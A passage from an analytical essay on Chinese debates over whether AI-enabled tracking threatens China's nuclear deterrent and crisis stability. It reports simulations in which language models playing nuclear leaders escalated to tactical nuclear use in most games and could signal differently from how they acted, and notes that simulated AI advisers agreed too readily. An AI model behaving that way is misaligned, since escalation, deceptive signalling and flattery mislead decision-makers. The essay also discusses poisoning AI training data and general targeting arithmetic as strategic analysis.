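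Carla Freeman, an American specialist on Chinese foreign policy, attributes unanswered calls less to calculation than to subordinates waiting for the leadership to decide. An officer who picks up the phone before the leadership has settled its position may say something his superiors later reject. Xi Jinping's reforms of 2015 and 2016 tightened his personal control of the Central Military Commission, which would strengthen this caution.

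The two explanations have different consequences for AI. If silence is a tactic, Beijing can end it when the danger becomes serious, and the textbook's confidence that crises can be controlled remains plausible. If officers cannot speak until the top leadership decides, Beijing will be least responsive in the first hours, when a clash between machines would move fastest. AI could give the leadership an accurate picture sooner, but it would not give a duty officer permission to answer. The incidents show that Beijing may not respond even when the line works, but none involved an exchange of fire between the two armed forces, so they do not show how Beijing would behave if one began.

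### Accidents

The textbook and the pessimists disagree most directly about accidental crises. The PLA National Defense University distinguishes these from deliberate crises and thinks they generally carry a rather small risk of running out of control. It considers brinkmanship more dangerous. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who warn of automatic outbreak and escalation, fear accidental crises most.

The university's view makes sense if both sides quickly recognise the accident, because neither wanted a fight and both can look for a way out. The university therefore warns officers not to mistake an isolated incident for a deliberate plan. Chinese leaders have found this difficult. The introduction to Kamphausen's volume notes that Beijing still regards the American bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 as deliberate, and still blames the United States for the 2001 collision between an American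 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan.

Neither incident led to war, however. After the 2001 collision, China held the American crew for 11 days while diplomats argued over the wording of a letter of regret. The two governments never agreed on what had happened, but they had time to negotiate an end to the crisis. This is good evidence that an accidental crisis can stay under control even when trust is poor. It may not apply to crises involving autonomous aircraft, because in 2001 there was only one collision and no other aircraft was programmed to respond to it.

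### Simulated crises

No one can test these arguments in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulated ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports one of the largest such simulations with language models. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

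At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, and threats provoked a stronger response more often than a concession. The simulation also included accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end and became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This fits the pessimists' argument that time pressure makes escalation more likely, although a deadline set by the rules of a game differs from a shortage of time to think. A known final turn gives a model a reason to gamble on that turn, however long it has to choose a move.

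Tong Zhao, the Chinese nuclear analyst, told *New Scientist* that the models may not understand stakes as people do. He also thought that very short timelines could give military planners more incentive to rely on AI. The possible difference in understanding limits what the games can show about human leaders, but the models' behaviour might still matter if planners come to rely on AI.

In an earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and gave language models the same scenario. People and models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. Behaviour varied between models and with the instructions, though telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the models simulated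 a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with one another far too easily.

That last flaw matters for anyone who hopes AI will help leaders keep control. A staff that rehearses a crisis with a model wants to hear objections, and these models produced few. Newer models may do better, and an armed force could train one to object more often, but the experiment shows that a headquarters should check for this flaw before relying on such a system.

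Games of this kind can isolate causes, because a researcher can change the deadline or the adviser, keep everything else the same and see whether the choices change. But they are a poor guide to how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne's 95 per cent figure comes from three models playing under one set of rules, with no real cities at risk. Neither experiment reproduced China's staged alerts or the fitting of warheads to missiles. Those steps take time and give leaders several chances to stop, which a model choosing from a list of actions does not have.

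## The view that AI-enabled tracking endangers missiles and submarines

About three-fifths of the warheads that outside analysts assign to China's forces are for mobile launchers and submarines, which survive by hiding. Some Chinese writers think AI will help an enemy find them. They argue that software will combine data from many sensors, allowing the enemy to locate and track the launchers and submarines and destroy them with conventional weapons. In their view, Beijing could then no longer be sure of retaliating, so both governments would feel pressure to act first in a crisis.

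### Finding a launcher and following it

Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing made the technical case for this view in 2021 in the Chinese periodical *Journal of Intelligence*. They warn that technologically advanced countries will be able to "detect, identify, track, and destroy" an opponent's mobile and concealed launchers (Su's translation). They expect governments to pursue AI-enabled tracking even though it makes deterrence less stable, because they think the main nuclear powers have no other way to gain an edge in nuclear intelligence.

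The four tasks they list are separate, and a launcher survives if the enemy fails at any of them. A sensor has to register something in the right place. An analyst has to tell a missile launcher from a fuel lorry or a decoy. Someone then has to track the launcher as it drives under cloud and through tunnels, and a weapon has to arrive before it moves again.

AI would help with the first three tasks largely by combining data from different sensors. For example, a radar satellite detects a long vehicle near a tunnel, a camera satellite photographs fresh wheel marks there two hours later, and a listening post intercepts a short radio message from the same valley. Each clue alone could easily mean nothing, but software that compared all three with years of earlier records might pick that valley out of thousands.

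Han Hongtao wrote in the Chinese journal *National Defence Technology* in 2022 that he expected AI to run unmanned reconnaissance and sort the large volume of data it produces. Han thought this might help commanders predict how an opponent would deploy and use its nuclear weapons. Wu Xiaolong and co-authors had written in 2020 that AI could predict where an enemy might place such weapons. Launcher crews have habits and heavy vehicles can use only some roads and bridges, so a good prediction greatly reduces the searching needed.

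Ding and Jiang list many American programmes that they think serve this purpose. They describe RQ-170 stealth drones that secretly drop sensors, and a system that turns the data into constantly updated pictures of mobile missile sites and patrol patterns. They cite a news report that the American military was using AI to predict nuclear missile launches. They also discuss the Global Information Dominance Experiment, a series of American military trials that, by their account, used AI to make predictions about submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

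This evidence varies in quality. Ding and Jiang's source for the drones is a 2015 journal article by two American scholars, published two years before the Pentagon started Project Maven, its best-known effort to analyse drone video with AI. In another of their examples, a team at the University of Missouri trained an algorithm to spot suspected Chinese air defence sites in satellite images. Such sites usually stay in one place and have a recognisable layout, so finding them is much easier than following a launcher that has left its base. The list is good evidence that the United States wants to track nuclear launchers, but it provides little evidence of how well the country can do so.

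### Destroying it without nuclear weapons

A nuclear warhead can wreck a launcher from a few kilometres away, while a conventional missile has to land very close to it. An attacker that knows only roughly where a launcher is therefore needs nuclear weapons, but better tracking makes a conventional attack more practical.

Chinese strategists worried that non-nuclear weapons could threaten nuclear forces before they wrote much about AI. In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter traces the concern to the idea of "non-nuclear strategic weapons", conventional weapons that can do a job once reserved for nuclear ones. In 2018 Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, argued that precision guidance and information networks had enabled long-range conventional weapons to threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. A year later, another Chinese analyst wrote that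 American progress in detecting, tracking and attacking missiles was weakening mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can devastate the other.

AI adds drone swarms to these older weapons. An opinion article in *PLA Daily* in July 2021 warned that swarms could get through several layers of air defence and strike first at China's means of nuclear counterattack. Their targets could include missiles and their carriers, the nuclear command system and early warning sensors. The article called the result "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

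Han explains that swarms might be better suited to this than missiles because an unmanned system can attack a hidden nuclear weapon as soon as it finds one. If a satellite finds a launcher and a missile fired from a distant ship takes an hour to arrive, the crew has an hour to drive away. A drone already overhead could attack within seconds.

Small drones would have trouble reaching China's launchers, however, because their range is limited and the launchers can operate deep inland, behind air defences and far from American bases. Sceptics such as Jia Zifang and Wang Dong doubt that AI fundamentally changes the survival chances of the great powers' nuclear weapons. Swarms would probably be more dangerous to radars and command posts near the coast, whose loss would still hurt China's ability to retaliate.

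Han's survey also describes how AI could help conventional precision weapons hit a nuclear force's main command and communication points, and help missile defences pick out incoming warheads faster. These threats reinforce one another because the improved interceptors would face fewer warheads.

An American president might also find a conventional attack easier to order than a nuclear one. Beijing would then have to choose between answering with nuclear weapons, which would appear to break its promise not to use them first, and waiting and possibly losing more of them.

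Zhang Dongdong took the argument further than most, writing in the Shanghai journal *Global Review* in 2022 that advanced AI would greatly improve the ability of any country, nuclear-armed or not, to disarm a nuclear power with conventional weapons. Taken literally, this would make American allies such as Japan and Australia potential threats to China's deterrent. Neither has anything like the sensors and missiles needed to disarm China alone, but both could contribute to an American campaign.

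### The smaller fleet

According to Richter, some Chinese writers make a similar case about submarines, arguing that AI and remote sensing would let unmanned underwater vehicles detect, follow and attack ballistic missile submarines. These vehicles are fairly cheap, so a navy could place many of them at the narrow passages that submarines must use to reach their patrol areas. Once one vehicle found a submarine, it and others could keep following the submarine or keep it out of certain waters.

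In December 2024 a scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote that Chinese researchers were studying the subject because China had fewer missile submarines than other nuclear powers and all of them performed worse. The claim about numbers is true only of the United States and Russia, since China has six boats and Britain and France have four each. Still, losing one boat reduces a small fleet's missile force by a larger share. China would lose 12 of its 72 submarine missiles, or a sixth, while the United States, with 14 boats, would lose about 7 per cent.

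Geography also makes Chinese submarines easier to track, since to reach deep water they must pass through areas that other navies can watch. The German broadcaster DW notes that control of Taiwan and the islands around it would give them direct access to deep water, where they would be a more credible second-strike force.

Chinese analysts see an opportunity as well as a threat, because China could use the same cheap vehicles against American submarines. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI could cut submarines' survival chance* (2025), Chinese defence scientists claim that a related AI system for hunting submarines could reduce a boat's chance of escape to 5 per cent. The system combines sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors and radar with data on the sea's temperature and saltiness. DW reported that Western military experts doubted the system posed an immediate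 threat to anyone's defence strategy.

The 5 per cent figure describes what a new system could achieve, and no navy has demonstrated it against a real opponent. But a Chinese strategist who believed it would have good reason to worry about China's own submarines, which are noisier than American ones and face a navy with far more experience of hunting submarines.

### From exposed missiles to early action

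Finding and destroying some missiles does not in itself make a crisis unstable. Chen, Ge and Song argue that a country able to do this efficiently would hope to use the ability in two ways. If a nuclear crisis were already escalating, it could destroy part of the opponent's force to limit the damage to itself. It might also hope to eliminate the whole force in a single strike, and they think this possibility alone would undermine nuclear deterrence.

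Limiting damage is a more realistic hope than disarming China completely. An attacker gains something from every missile it destroys, and gains most when it thinks nuclear war is about to begin anyway, but to disarm China completely it would have to find nearly all of China's nuclear forces at once. Imperfect tracking could therefore tempt a government to strike in the last stage of a crisis, even though it would be no use for a surprise attack in peacetime.

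Zhang Dongdong is more concerned with what would happen before any attack. Zhang predicts that governments will stop accepting each other's vulnerability and start trying to exploit it, and describes the outcome with the same phrase as *PLA Daily*. Zhang argues that even a country that does not intend to strike first might want the ability to do so, because it would gain bargaining power. For example, an American government that believed it could disarm China might press harder in a dispute over Taiwan. Beijing has long wanted to prevent this kind of pressure. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research organisation, China has worked for decades on a second-strike capability to establish mutual vulnerability with the United States.

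Ding and Jiang base their version on the balance between attack and defence. They write that AI may improve American nuclear weapons and aircraft, weaken China's second strike, and strengthen American missile defences. They argue that all three changes favour the United States, and that nuclear war becomes more likely when the attacker has the advantage.

Chinese strategists who hold this view think the incentive to strike first is mainly Washington's. This fits China's official policy, which rules out a Chinese first strike, and few Chinese scholars would want to argue in print that Beijing might abandon it. But the logic applies to both sides. If Chinese leaders feared losing their missiles within hours, they could send launchers out of their tunnels, fit warheads early, or order a launch on an unconfirmed warning. Washington could read any of these steps as a sign that an attack was coming.

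The last part of the argument, about how an American president would use tracking sensors, rests on less evidence than the technical part. Chinese writers can point to real American sensor programmes, but they have to infer a president's decisions from theory, which leaves out a great deal. Even a small tracking failure could lead to the destruction of several American cities, which gives any president a strong reason to avoid relying on a new and untested system.

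### When doubt is enough

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng proposed a stronger form of the argument in 2019. They accept that nuclear deterrence depends on credible retaliation, but argue that AI need only "weaken the credibility" of retaliation to cause trouble, even if it doesn't destroy a country's ability to retaliate.

The credibility of China's deterrent depends on whether both American and Chinese leaders believe that China could strike back. If American leaders doubt it, they may take bigger risks, and Chinese leaders who doubt it may act early to save their force. AI could affect the two groups' beliefs differently.

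Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers and both governments' best guess is that an American first strike would destroy 60 of them. The governments may be more or less sure of that guess. Planners on each side prepare for the outcome that would be worst for them.

| Launchers a first strike might destroy | Survivors Beijing can count on | Survivors Washington must allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 40 | 40 |
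| 50 to 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 to 90 | 10 | 70 |
| 22 to 98 | 2 | 78 |

The middle of the range is 60 in every row, but as the uncertainty grows, the number of survivors Beijing can rely on falls from 40 to 2, and the number Washington has to fear almost doubles. If AI mainly makes the result of an attack harder to predict, it should frighten Chinese planners and make American planners more cautious. Chen and Zhu's argument is thus a better explanation of why China might build more weapons or put its forces on alert than of why the United States would attack. To tempt Washington to attack, AI would also have to raise the lower end of the range, which would require sensors that work.

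Chen and Zhu's version is still harder to refute than Chen, Ge and Song's technical case, which a critic can answer with evidence about mountains, tunnels and cloud. To refute Chen and Zhu's, a critic would have to show that Chinese leaders remain confident in their missiles, which no outsider can easily know. It is also hard to show because the United States does not reveal how many launchers it can find, so Beijing cannot easily rule out a high figure.

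Yet the same difficulty makes the argument hard to confirm. Almost any new technology might weaken someone's confidence, and Chen and Zhu do not say how much doubt would change a government's behaviour. China has also long lived with doubt, going back to the years when it relied on hiding the size of its arsenal.

American leaders could also become too confident in their ability to track launchers. One of the Chinese passages that Su translates predicts that countries will disguise their mobile launchers, or change their design, to fool intelligent sensors, and that an opponent might "contaminate" the data a system learns from. If such tricks worked and American leaders did not notice, they might believe they had found nearly every launcher when they had found only half, and could start a war because of that mistake.

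Some Chinese scholars expect AI to weaken deterrence for reasons unrelated to tracking. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao argued in 2024 that AI would reduce the value of nuclear deterrence because the technology spreads easily and its use is hard to trace. A threat to retaliate deters less if the victim cannot tell who attacked. This problem would remain even if every Chinese launcher were safe from attack.

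In July 2026, *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, still asked whether AI would strengthen or erode stability, but its introduction assumed that military operations were becoming much easier to observe.

### Fifty-eight articles and a missile gap

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) covers a broader range of Chinese opinion. It examines 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. It uses a common framework to analyse what each article argued about AI's effects on military capabilities and strategic stability. It focuses on these writers because people who work on AI daily might reveal more than official plans, which critics tend to dismiss as empty rhetoric.

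The experts expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of military forces, and were optimistic about using machine learning to track and strike them. They also believed AI would undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. Their most common reasons were that it could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and that it could reduce a country's ability to retaliate.

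The study shows that the fear was common among specialists, but most of the American systems that worried them were not designed to hunt nuclear missiles. The main examples were the AGM-158C, an anti-ship missile that uses AI; software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks; and programs for training and decision support. The experts thought these could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems or leave it less time to respond to an attack. An anti-ship missile could help defeat China at sea but would be of little use against a launcher in the mountains. The study therefore gives more support to a general fear for China's ability to retaliate than to the specific claim that AI will find mobile launchers.

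CSET also found that the experts tended to overestimate American military AI. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment and "intelligentised" weapons. CSET compared this with the Cold War "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead.

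CSET judged exaggeration by comparing the Chinese estimates with open sources, which leave out the secret programmes most likely to matter for tracking nuclear missiles. Some of the estimates may therefore have been more accurate than they appeared. The articles are also at least six years old, and AI has improved greatly since then. A forecast that was far too high in 2020 could be reasonable now, although better software does not remove the physical limits on what a satellite or sonar can detect.

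An exaggerated fear can still change what a government does. The United States went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, although its leaders knew by then that the missile gap did not exist in the form they had feared. Drawing on Li Bin's work on arms control, Ding and Jiang write that a country's decisions about weapons are more likely to follow from its sense of threat than from the threat itself, so too strong a sense of threat can lead it to overreact and start an arms race.

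There is some evidence of this in the Chinese articles. CSET found that the experts often used the gap with the United States to justify faster research and more investment in AI and intelligent weapons. Some may have believed in the gap, and others may have found it a useful argument for funding, since many worked for institutions that would receive the money. Either motive could lead to more weapons. But the articles show only what specialists asked for, not whether the leaders who approved China's programmes shared the fear or acted because of it.

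According to the Brookings essay, Chinese and American experts are also both highly sensitive to changes in the other country's policies and technologies and less sensitive to changes at home. A Chinese expert may therefore see an American tracking project as a direct threat while regarding China's own work on finding submarines as ordinary defence.

CSET advised American military leaders to weigh the costs and benefits before rushing to build some of the most promising systems, such as a surveillance system that would track Chinese mobile launchers autonomously. It was unsure whether China would show restraint in return. Even if the United States decided against such a system, it would have trouble proving this to Beijing. Ding and Jiang point out that inspectors have traditionally checked physical things such as missile launchers and test sites, whereas military AI is largely software that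 can run on ordinary computers and change within weeks.

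## The view that China's retaliatory force will survive

Some Chinese scholars expect AI to improve American surveillance without depriving China of its second-strike capability. Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University made the fullest case for this in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), an article on how AI changes war. They think AI will greatly affect conventional fighting but have very little effect on the nuclear balance, mostly because better software cannot change the physical conditions in which missiles hide and fly.

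### Seeing a missile and destroying it

Jia and Wang had in mind the neural networks of 2020, which did best at tasks with clear boundaries, fixed rules and a measurable result, such as playing Go or recognising images. They call AI an "enabler", meaning that it improves an armed force's sensors and weapons but does not replace them. They complain that other scholars blur the line between what such systems can do and science fiction.

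Their main point about surveillance is that software can only process signals that a sensor has picked up. Citing the American research organisation RAND, they add that there is little data for training software to track nuclear forces, and that the opponent is trying to deceive it. Their example of a missing signal is the hypersonic missile, which may fly too low and give off too little heat for existing American sensors to detect. The principle is sound, but the difficulty of detecting a missile in flight has little bearing on whether a launcher can be found on an open road, where a satellite can photograph it in clear weather.

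These strategists argue that even with better surveillance, an attacker would struggle to destroy what it found. A drone with a conventional warhead cannot break a hardened silo, and a drone with a nuclear warhead would be less effective than a ballistic missile. Drones would have great difficulty finding and hitting every launcher in mountain caverns deep inside a large country. The number of underwater drones is limited, so they could hardly find and sink every ballistic missile submarine in the open ocean.

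Richter's article for the Jamestown Foundation reports the same points, attributing those about silos and launchers to "some experts" and the one about underwater drones to "others". But all of these points match a single page of Jia and Wang's article, so they are the opinion of two scholars and not evidence of a wider school of thought.

The argument depends heavily on the word "every". An attacker that destroyed 95 per cent of China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers would leave about seven, which could still devastate several American cities. This is a strong reply to a plan to disarm China completely, but a weaker one to an attacker that only wants to limit the damage from a war it already expects. It also does not answer Chen and Zhu's point that doubt alone can cause trouble. The point about silos is narrow too, because it rules out an attack by drones but not one by the accurate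 nuclear missiles that the United States already has.

### Getting through the defences

Jia and Wang also doubt that AI will stop many of the missiles that China fires in return. A swarm of drones could in theory attack a missile while it is still climbing, but the drones would have to be close to a launch site deep inside China. Later in the flight, the warhead moves too fast for any drone, so defenders would still need fast interceptor missiles. AI would help mainly by recognising targets, which Jia and Wang consider a small gain because it would not make the interceptors cheaper or the whole system more reliable. Hypersonic weapons are even harder to intercept because they manoeuvre and defenders cannot calculate their path.

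Recognising targets may matter more than they acknowledge. In an example with invented numbers, each Chinese warhead travels with four decoys, and the defender has 40 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of destroying whatever it attacks. The results are averages.

| Warheads launched | Warheads that arrive if the defender cannot recognise decoys | Warheads that arrive if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 196 | 180 |
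| 20 | 16 | 5 |

Perfect recognition makes little difference against 200 warheads because the defender soon runs out of interceptors, but it cuts the number that arrive by more than two-thirds when there are only 20. Jia and Wang are therefore right about missile defence only if they are also right that most of the force survives the first strike.

If both claims hold, neither side has a reason to attack first, and the nuclear balance stays stable. Jia and Wang add in a footnote that a country with a reliable second strike does not need to launch on warning, so its leaders have more time to decide. China has since been building the satellites and radars that an early warning counterstrike would require, which suggests that its leaders do not want to depend on absorbing an attack before retaliating.

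### A claim about conventional war

Jia and Wang go further and argue that AI makes war between China and the United States less likely. Both armed forces depend on a limited number of key points, such as air bases, aircraft carriers, large radars and command centres, and each can already destroy the other's with precise conventional weapons. AI will make such attacks more efficient but will not remove the dependence, because aircraft will still need runways and powerful radars will still need large antennas. A war would therefore quickly cripple both sides, and Jia and Wang expect this prospect to deter them.

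If one side could cripple the other before it replied, exposed bases would give an advantage to whoever attacked first. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because some weapons survive to retaliate. Jia and Wang suggest that drone swarms might one day avoid it in a conventional war by fighting on after their headquarters had been destroyed, but they present this as a distant possibility. They also dismiss theories about the balance between attack and defence as outdated in the information age, whereas Ding and Jiang rely on that balance when they warn that AI makes a nuclear war more likely.

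Jia and Wang acknowledge two dangers. The first is that a country whose conventional forces were in relative decline might gamble on its nuclear superiority. The second is that conventional and nuclear forces may be hard to separate, as Zhao Tong and Li Bin pointed out in a paper that Jia and Wang quote. American underwater drones sent to hunt China's attack submarines could also threaten its ballistic missile submarines. Beijing might not be able to tell which the United States was after and might respond forcefully, which Washington could take as aggression. The crisis could grow in this way even if China lost no ballistic missile submarines.

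### Cai and Dai's composite model

Cai Cuihong, who studies China-US relations at Fudan University, approached the question with a broader idea of stability. In an earlier essay, *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, Cai noted that some people had called AI and unmanned vehicles the "second nuclear weapon", and asked whether AI would affect great-power relations as profoundly as nuclear weapons had. Cai and Dai (2022) built a model to answer that question in *The Impact Path of Artificial Intelligence on Shaping the Composite Strategic Stability*. According to Ding and Jiang, Cai and Dai divide theories of strategic stability into classic, military and composite ones.

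In the model, AI can affect stability in several ways, only some of which involve nuclear weapons. One is by improving leaders' decisions. A command system that reasons and predicts could give leaders a fuller picture of the battlefield, simulate both sides' deployments and estimate the probability of each possible outcome. This helps stability because a government that knows the likely harm from a move is less likely to make it by mistake.

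Another path is through misjudgement, where AI does harm. Besides misread intentions, Cai and Dai name two causes of misjudgement. Accidents and deliberate interference may produce false signals, and political bots may mislead decision-makers with false information. Either could also undermine the benefit on the first path, since a system that calculates probabilities from false data will give leaders precise but wrong answers.

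Cai and Dai side with the sceptics on deterrence. They expect AI to affect conventional deterrence first and nuclear deterrence less, at least in the short term. They argue that reconnaissance, targeting and early warning against nuclear weapons still have too little data, which is also difficult to analyse. Machine learning is better suited to conventional forces because, as Jia and Wang point out, armed forces collect data on them in every exercise and patrol, while a nuclear force spends most of its time in storage or in hiding.

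Cai and Dai follow Jia and Wang closely on the survival of nuclear forces, and several of their sentences match the 2020 article almost word for word. The two articles therefore make one argument about survival, which Cai and Dai endorsed but did not test again.

### Ways to fool the search

The side hiding its launchers can also make the searcher's AI less reliable. A Chinese passage in Su's bibliography predicts disguised launchers and contaminated training data, but Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing only may have written it. The reference cites page 14 of an article that begins on page 87. Page 14 fits a different article, by these three scholars, which the bibliography cites several times. If they did write the passage, they made the technical case that AI can track launchers and also explained how to defeat that tracking.

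Decoys are the oldest way to protect the launchers. If China gave each of its 132 mobile intercontinental launchers three dummies that looked the same to American sensors, an attacker would have 528 targets to hit instead of 132. AI makes this deception harder because it can compare data from different kinds of sensors. An inflatable launcher might look real in a photograph, but its shallow wheel marks and lack of engine heat could still reveal that it is a dummy.

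A neural network trained on thousands of pictures of one type of launcher identifies it by the features those pictures share, such as its length, the number of axles and the tube on top. Adding a false roof or a frame that alters the outline may be enough to make the network classify the launcher as an ordinary lorry. The searcher can set the system to accept looser matches, but it will then flag many more real lorries.

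Corrupting the training data takes longer and can do more damage. An article in *PLA Daily*, which Richter cites, describes how an adversary could work out what information a model relies on, then expose or hide information so that the model's conclusions are wrong. A missile brigade could, for instance, use the same three valleys in every peacetime exercise and keep others for war. American software trained on those exercises would then search the wrong valleys in a war.

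According to the passage in Su's bibliography, the results of such systems are often difficult to verify in the real world. That gives an American president another reason not to attack, but it also leaves Chinese commanders unsure whether their deception has worked, so deception probably does more to protect the missiles than to reassure the commanders.

### How widespread the confidence is

Su and Jingdong Yuan compiled the bibliography for the European Leadership Network, a security research group. They found that Chinese experts disagree about how far AI affects nuclear deterrence. They reported overall confidence that strategic stability can hold, both because nuclear powers had so far used AI only tentatively in their nuclear forces and because those powers were working hard to protect their missiles by hardening, hiding and duplicating them.

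This finding is more hopeful than that of CSET's 2020 study, in which the experts believed AI would undermine stability. The bibliography does not count how many experts hold each view, and four of the seven passages it quotes on strategic stability are pessimistic. The three hopeful ones come from Jia and Wang and from Cai and Dai, and the two pairs share most of their reasoning. The finding may well reflect wider reading than the quotations show, but it is the compilers' judgement, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the majority view of Chinese experts.

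### The argument in 2026

Jia and Wang warned in their conclusion that AI might stagnate for a long time or suddenly leap ahead. It has since leapt ahead, and is no longer just a tool for narrow, well-defined tasks, as they described it. AI agents now plan and do long, open-ended work with little supervision. In a search for launchers, an agent could guess where a brigade had gone, ask for new images, compare them with years of records and revise its guess, and thousands of agents could do so at once. This removes much of the shortage of human analysts, so faint signals that people once ignored may become useful, although no agent can recover a signal that never reached a sensor.

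The lack of data is a more durable obstacle. *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI* (Cai and Zhang 2025), a study of how countries other than the great powers acquire the technology, still counts dependence on data among its basic traits. Cai and Zhang report, without giving figures, that drone software Pakistan trained on its own operations worked better in the country's mountains than the original Chinese systems. If they are right, the United States would need to train its software on many examples of Chinese launchers in Chinese terrain, which are hard to collect. Allies could help, since Japan and Australia share data with Washington, according to Cai and Zhang.

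The claim that there are too few drones has weakened, though less than it may seem. Cai and Zhang point out that copying trained software to thousands of drones costs almost nothing. The drones themselves still cost money, and an underwater drone that must stay at sea for weeks needs a hull, batteries and sonar. The physical obstacles have changed least. Mountain tunnels still hide launchers from satellites, and a small drone still cannot break a silo.

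Jia and Wang took the small size of China's arsenal in 2019 as proof that Beijing was confident its weapons would survive. The arsenal has since more than doubled. By the same reasoning, this would mean Beijing has become less confident, though it may have had other motives for building more.

Jia and Wang returned to AI in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025), an article on generative AI and international security. They accept that the new systems are better than those of 2015 to 2020 at reasoning and at open-ended problems. But they say that generative AI cannot directly process battlefield images, sound or electromagnetic signals, and that it is unsuited to complex military planning. They cite a 2023 article for this, although they also note that leading models can now handle several kinds of media. Even if this limit holds, it would apply only to generative tools. In 2020 they had said that deep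 learning handles images, sound and electromagnetic signals especially well.

Jia and Wang do not return to the survival of nuclear forces in their 2025 article, but they are less hopeful about AI and war than they were in 2020, when they expected AI to make a war between great powers less likely. They now argue that generative AI raises the risk of conflict through propaganda. A government could flood another country with false stories about foreign threats until that country's public and leaders came to see war as likely and overreacted to real dangers. Cai and Zhang also see harm outside the nuclear balance. They conclude that the spread of military AI leaves leaders less time to decide, though it also restrains states by making them depend on each other's supply chains.

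## How hard it is to find mobile launchers and submarines

Chinese writers rarely quantify how hard missiles are to find, whether they fear AI-aided tracking or dismiss it. Arithmetic and a few published models provide partial estimates, which suggest that China's mobile launchers are easy to target in their garrisons and much harder to target after they disperse. Its submarines are vulnerable even without AI, mainly because they are few, noisy and often in port.

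### From a sighting to a strike

Detecting, identifying and tracking a launcher are only the first three of six steps towards destroying it. A commander then has to order an attack, a weapon has to fly to the spot, and someone has to check whether the attack worked. To succeed nine times in ten, the attacker needs a success rate of about 98 per cent at each step.

AI speeds up identifying the object, handing off its tracking between sensors and checking the damage, because these steps consist of handling information. It does not bring a satellite overhead sooner or make a missile fly faster. A president may also take longer to decide whether to start a nuclear war than the machines take to complete all their steps.

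In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a launcher as it drives off at 40 kilometres an hour. Analysts take 20 minutes to identify it, officers take 10 to assign a weapon, and the missile takes 30 to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI cut the analysis to 20 seconds, as in the American project that Ding and Jiang describe, the launcher would have about 40 minutes to move, and the area would shrink to a little over 2,200 square kilometres.

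The next table assumes that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. It ignores the overlap between blasts, so an attacker would need more warheads than the table shows.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Farthest the launcher can be | Area it could be in | Warheads needed to cover the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 km | 140 sq km | 5 |
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 800 sq km | 28 |
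| 40 minutes | 27 km | 2,200 sq km | 79 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,000 sq km | 178 |

The area where a launcher could be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen, so a delay six times as long makes the area 36 times as large. A new sighting just before impact is therefore more useful than a better analysis of an old one.

The American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that tracking mobile launchers is becoming practical. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), they assume that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft would add to the coverage. Satellites alone would not be enough. If a launcher left just after a pass and a missile took another 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher would have 54 minutes to move and could be anywhere within about 4,000 square kilometres. Drones would have to watch it for most of that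 time, or the missile would need new directions in flight. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* identifies the main hurdle as doing this for all of a country's launchers in time.

### Roads, tunnels and lorries

A circle on a map overstates where the launcher can go, because a heavy vehicle needs roads that can bear it. On a single mountain road with no side roads, an hour's drive in either direction gives it 80 kilometres of road to hide on, and about 14 warheads would cover that. A dense road network brings the number of warheads needed back up towards the figure in the table, and decoys raise it further.

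Radar can detect launchers through cloud that blocks cameras, but a tunnel hides them from both. An enemy that saw a launcher enter a tunnel would know roughly where it was and might try to seal it in. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites with conventional weapons and block access to them. But to trap the launcher, the enemy would need to know about every exit. Kristensen and colleagues think no adversary could stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles if its launchers were in tunnels across vast mountain areas.

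Ordinary traffic also protects launchers. Suppose satellites can see 100 launchers and a million heavy lorries, and a program recognises 95 of the launchers and mistakes only one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It would raise 1,095 alarms, 1,000 of them false. A second sensor with the same accuracy could cut the false alarms to one and still confirm about 90 launchers, but only if it made different mistakes from the first.

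Commercial suppliers already combine data from different sensors. In Space4Peace's *Countering missile threats ‘left of launch’*, an executive at the satellite company Vantor describes adding radar, infrared and laser data to ordinary photographs to explain activity around a site. Explaining activity around a site is easier than following one vehicle after it leaves.

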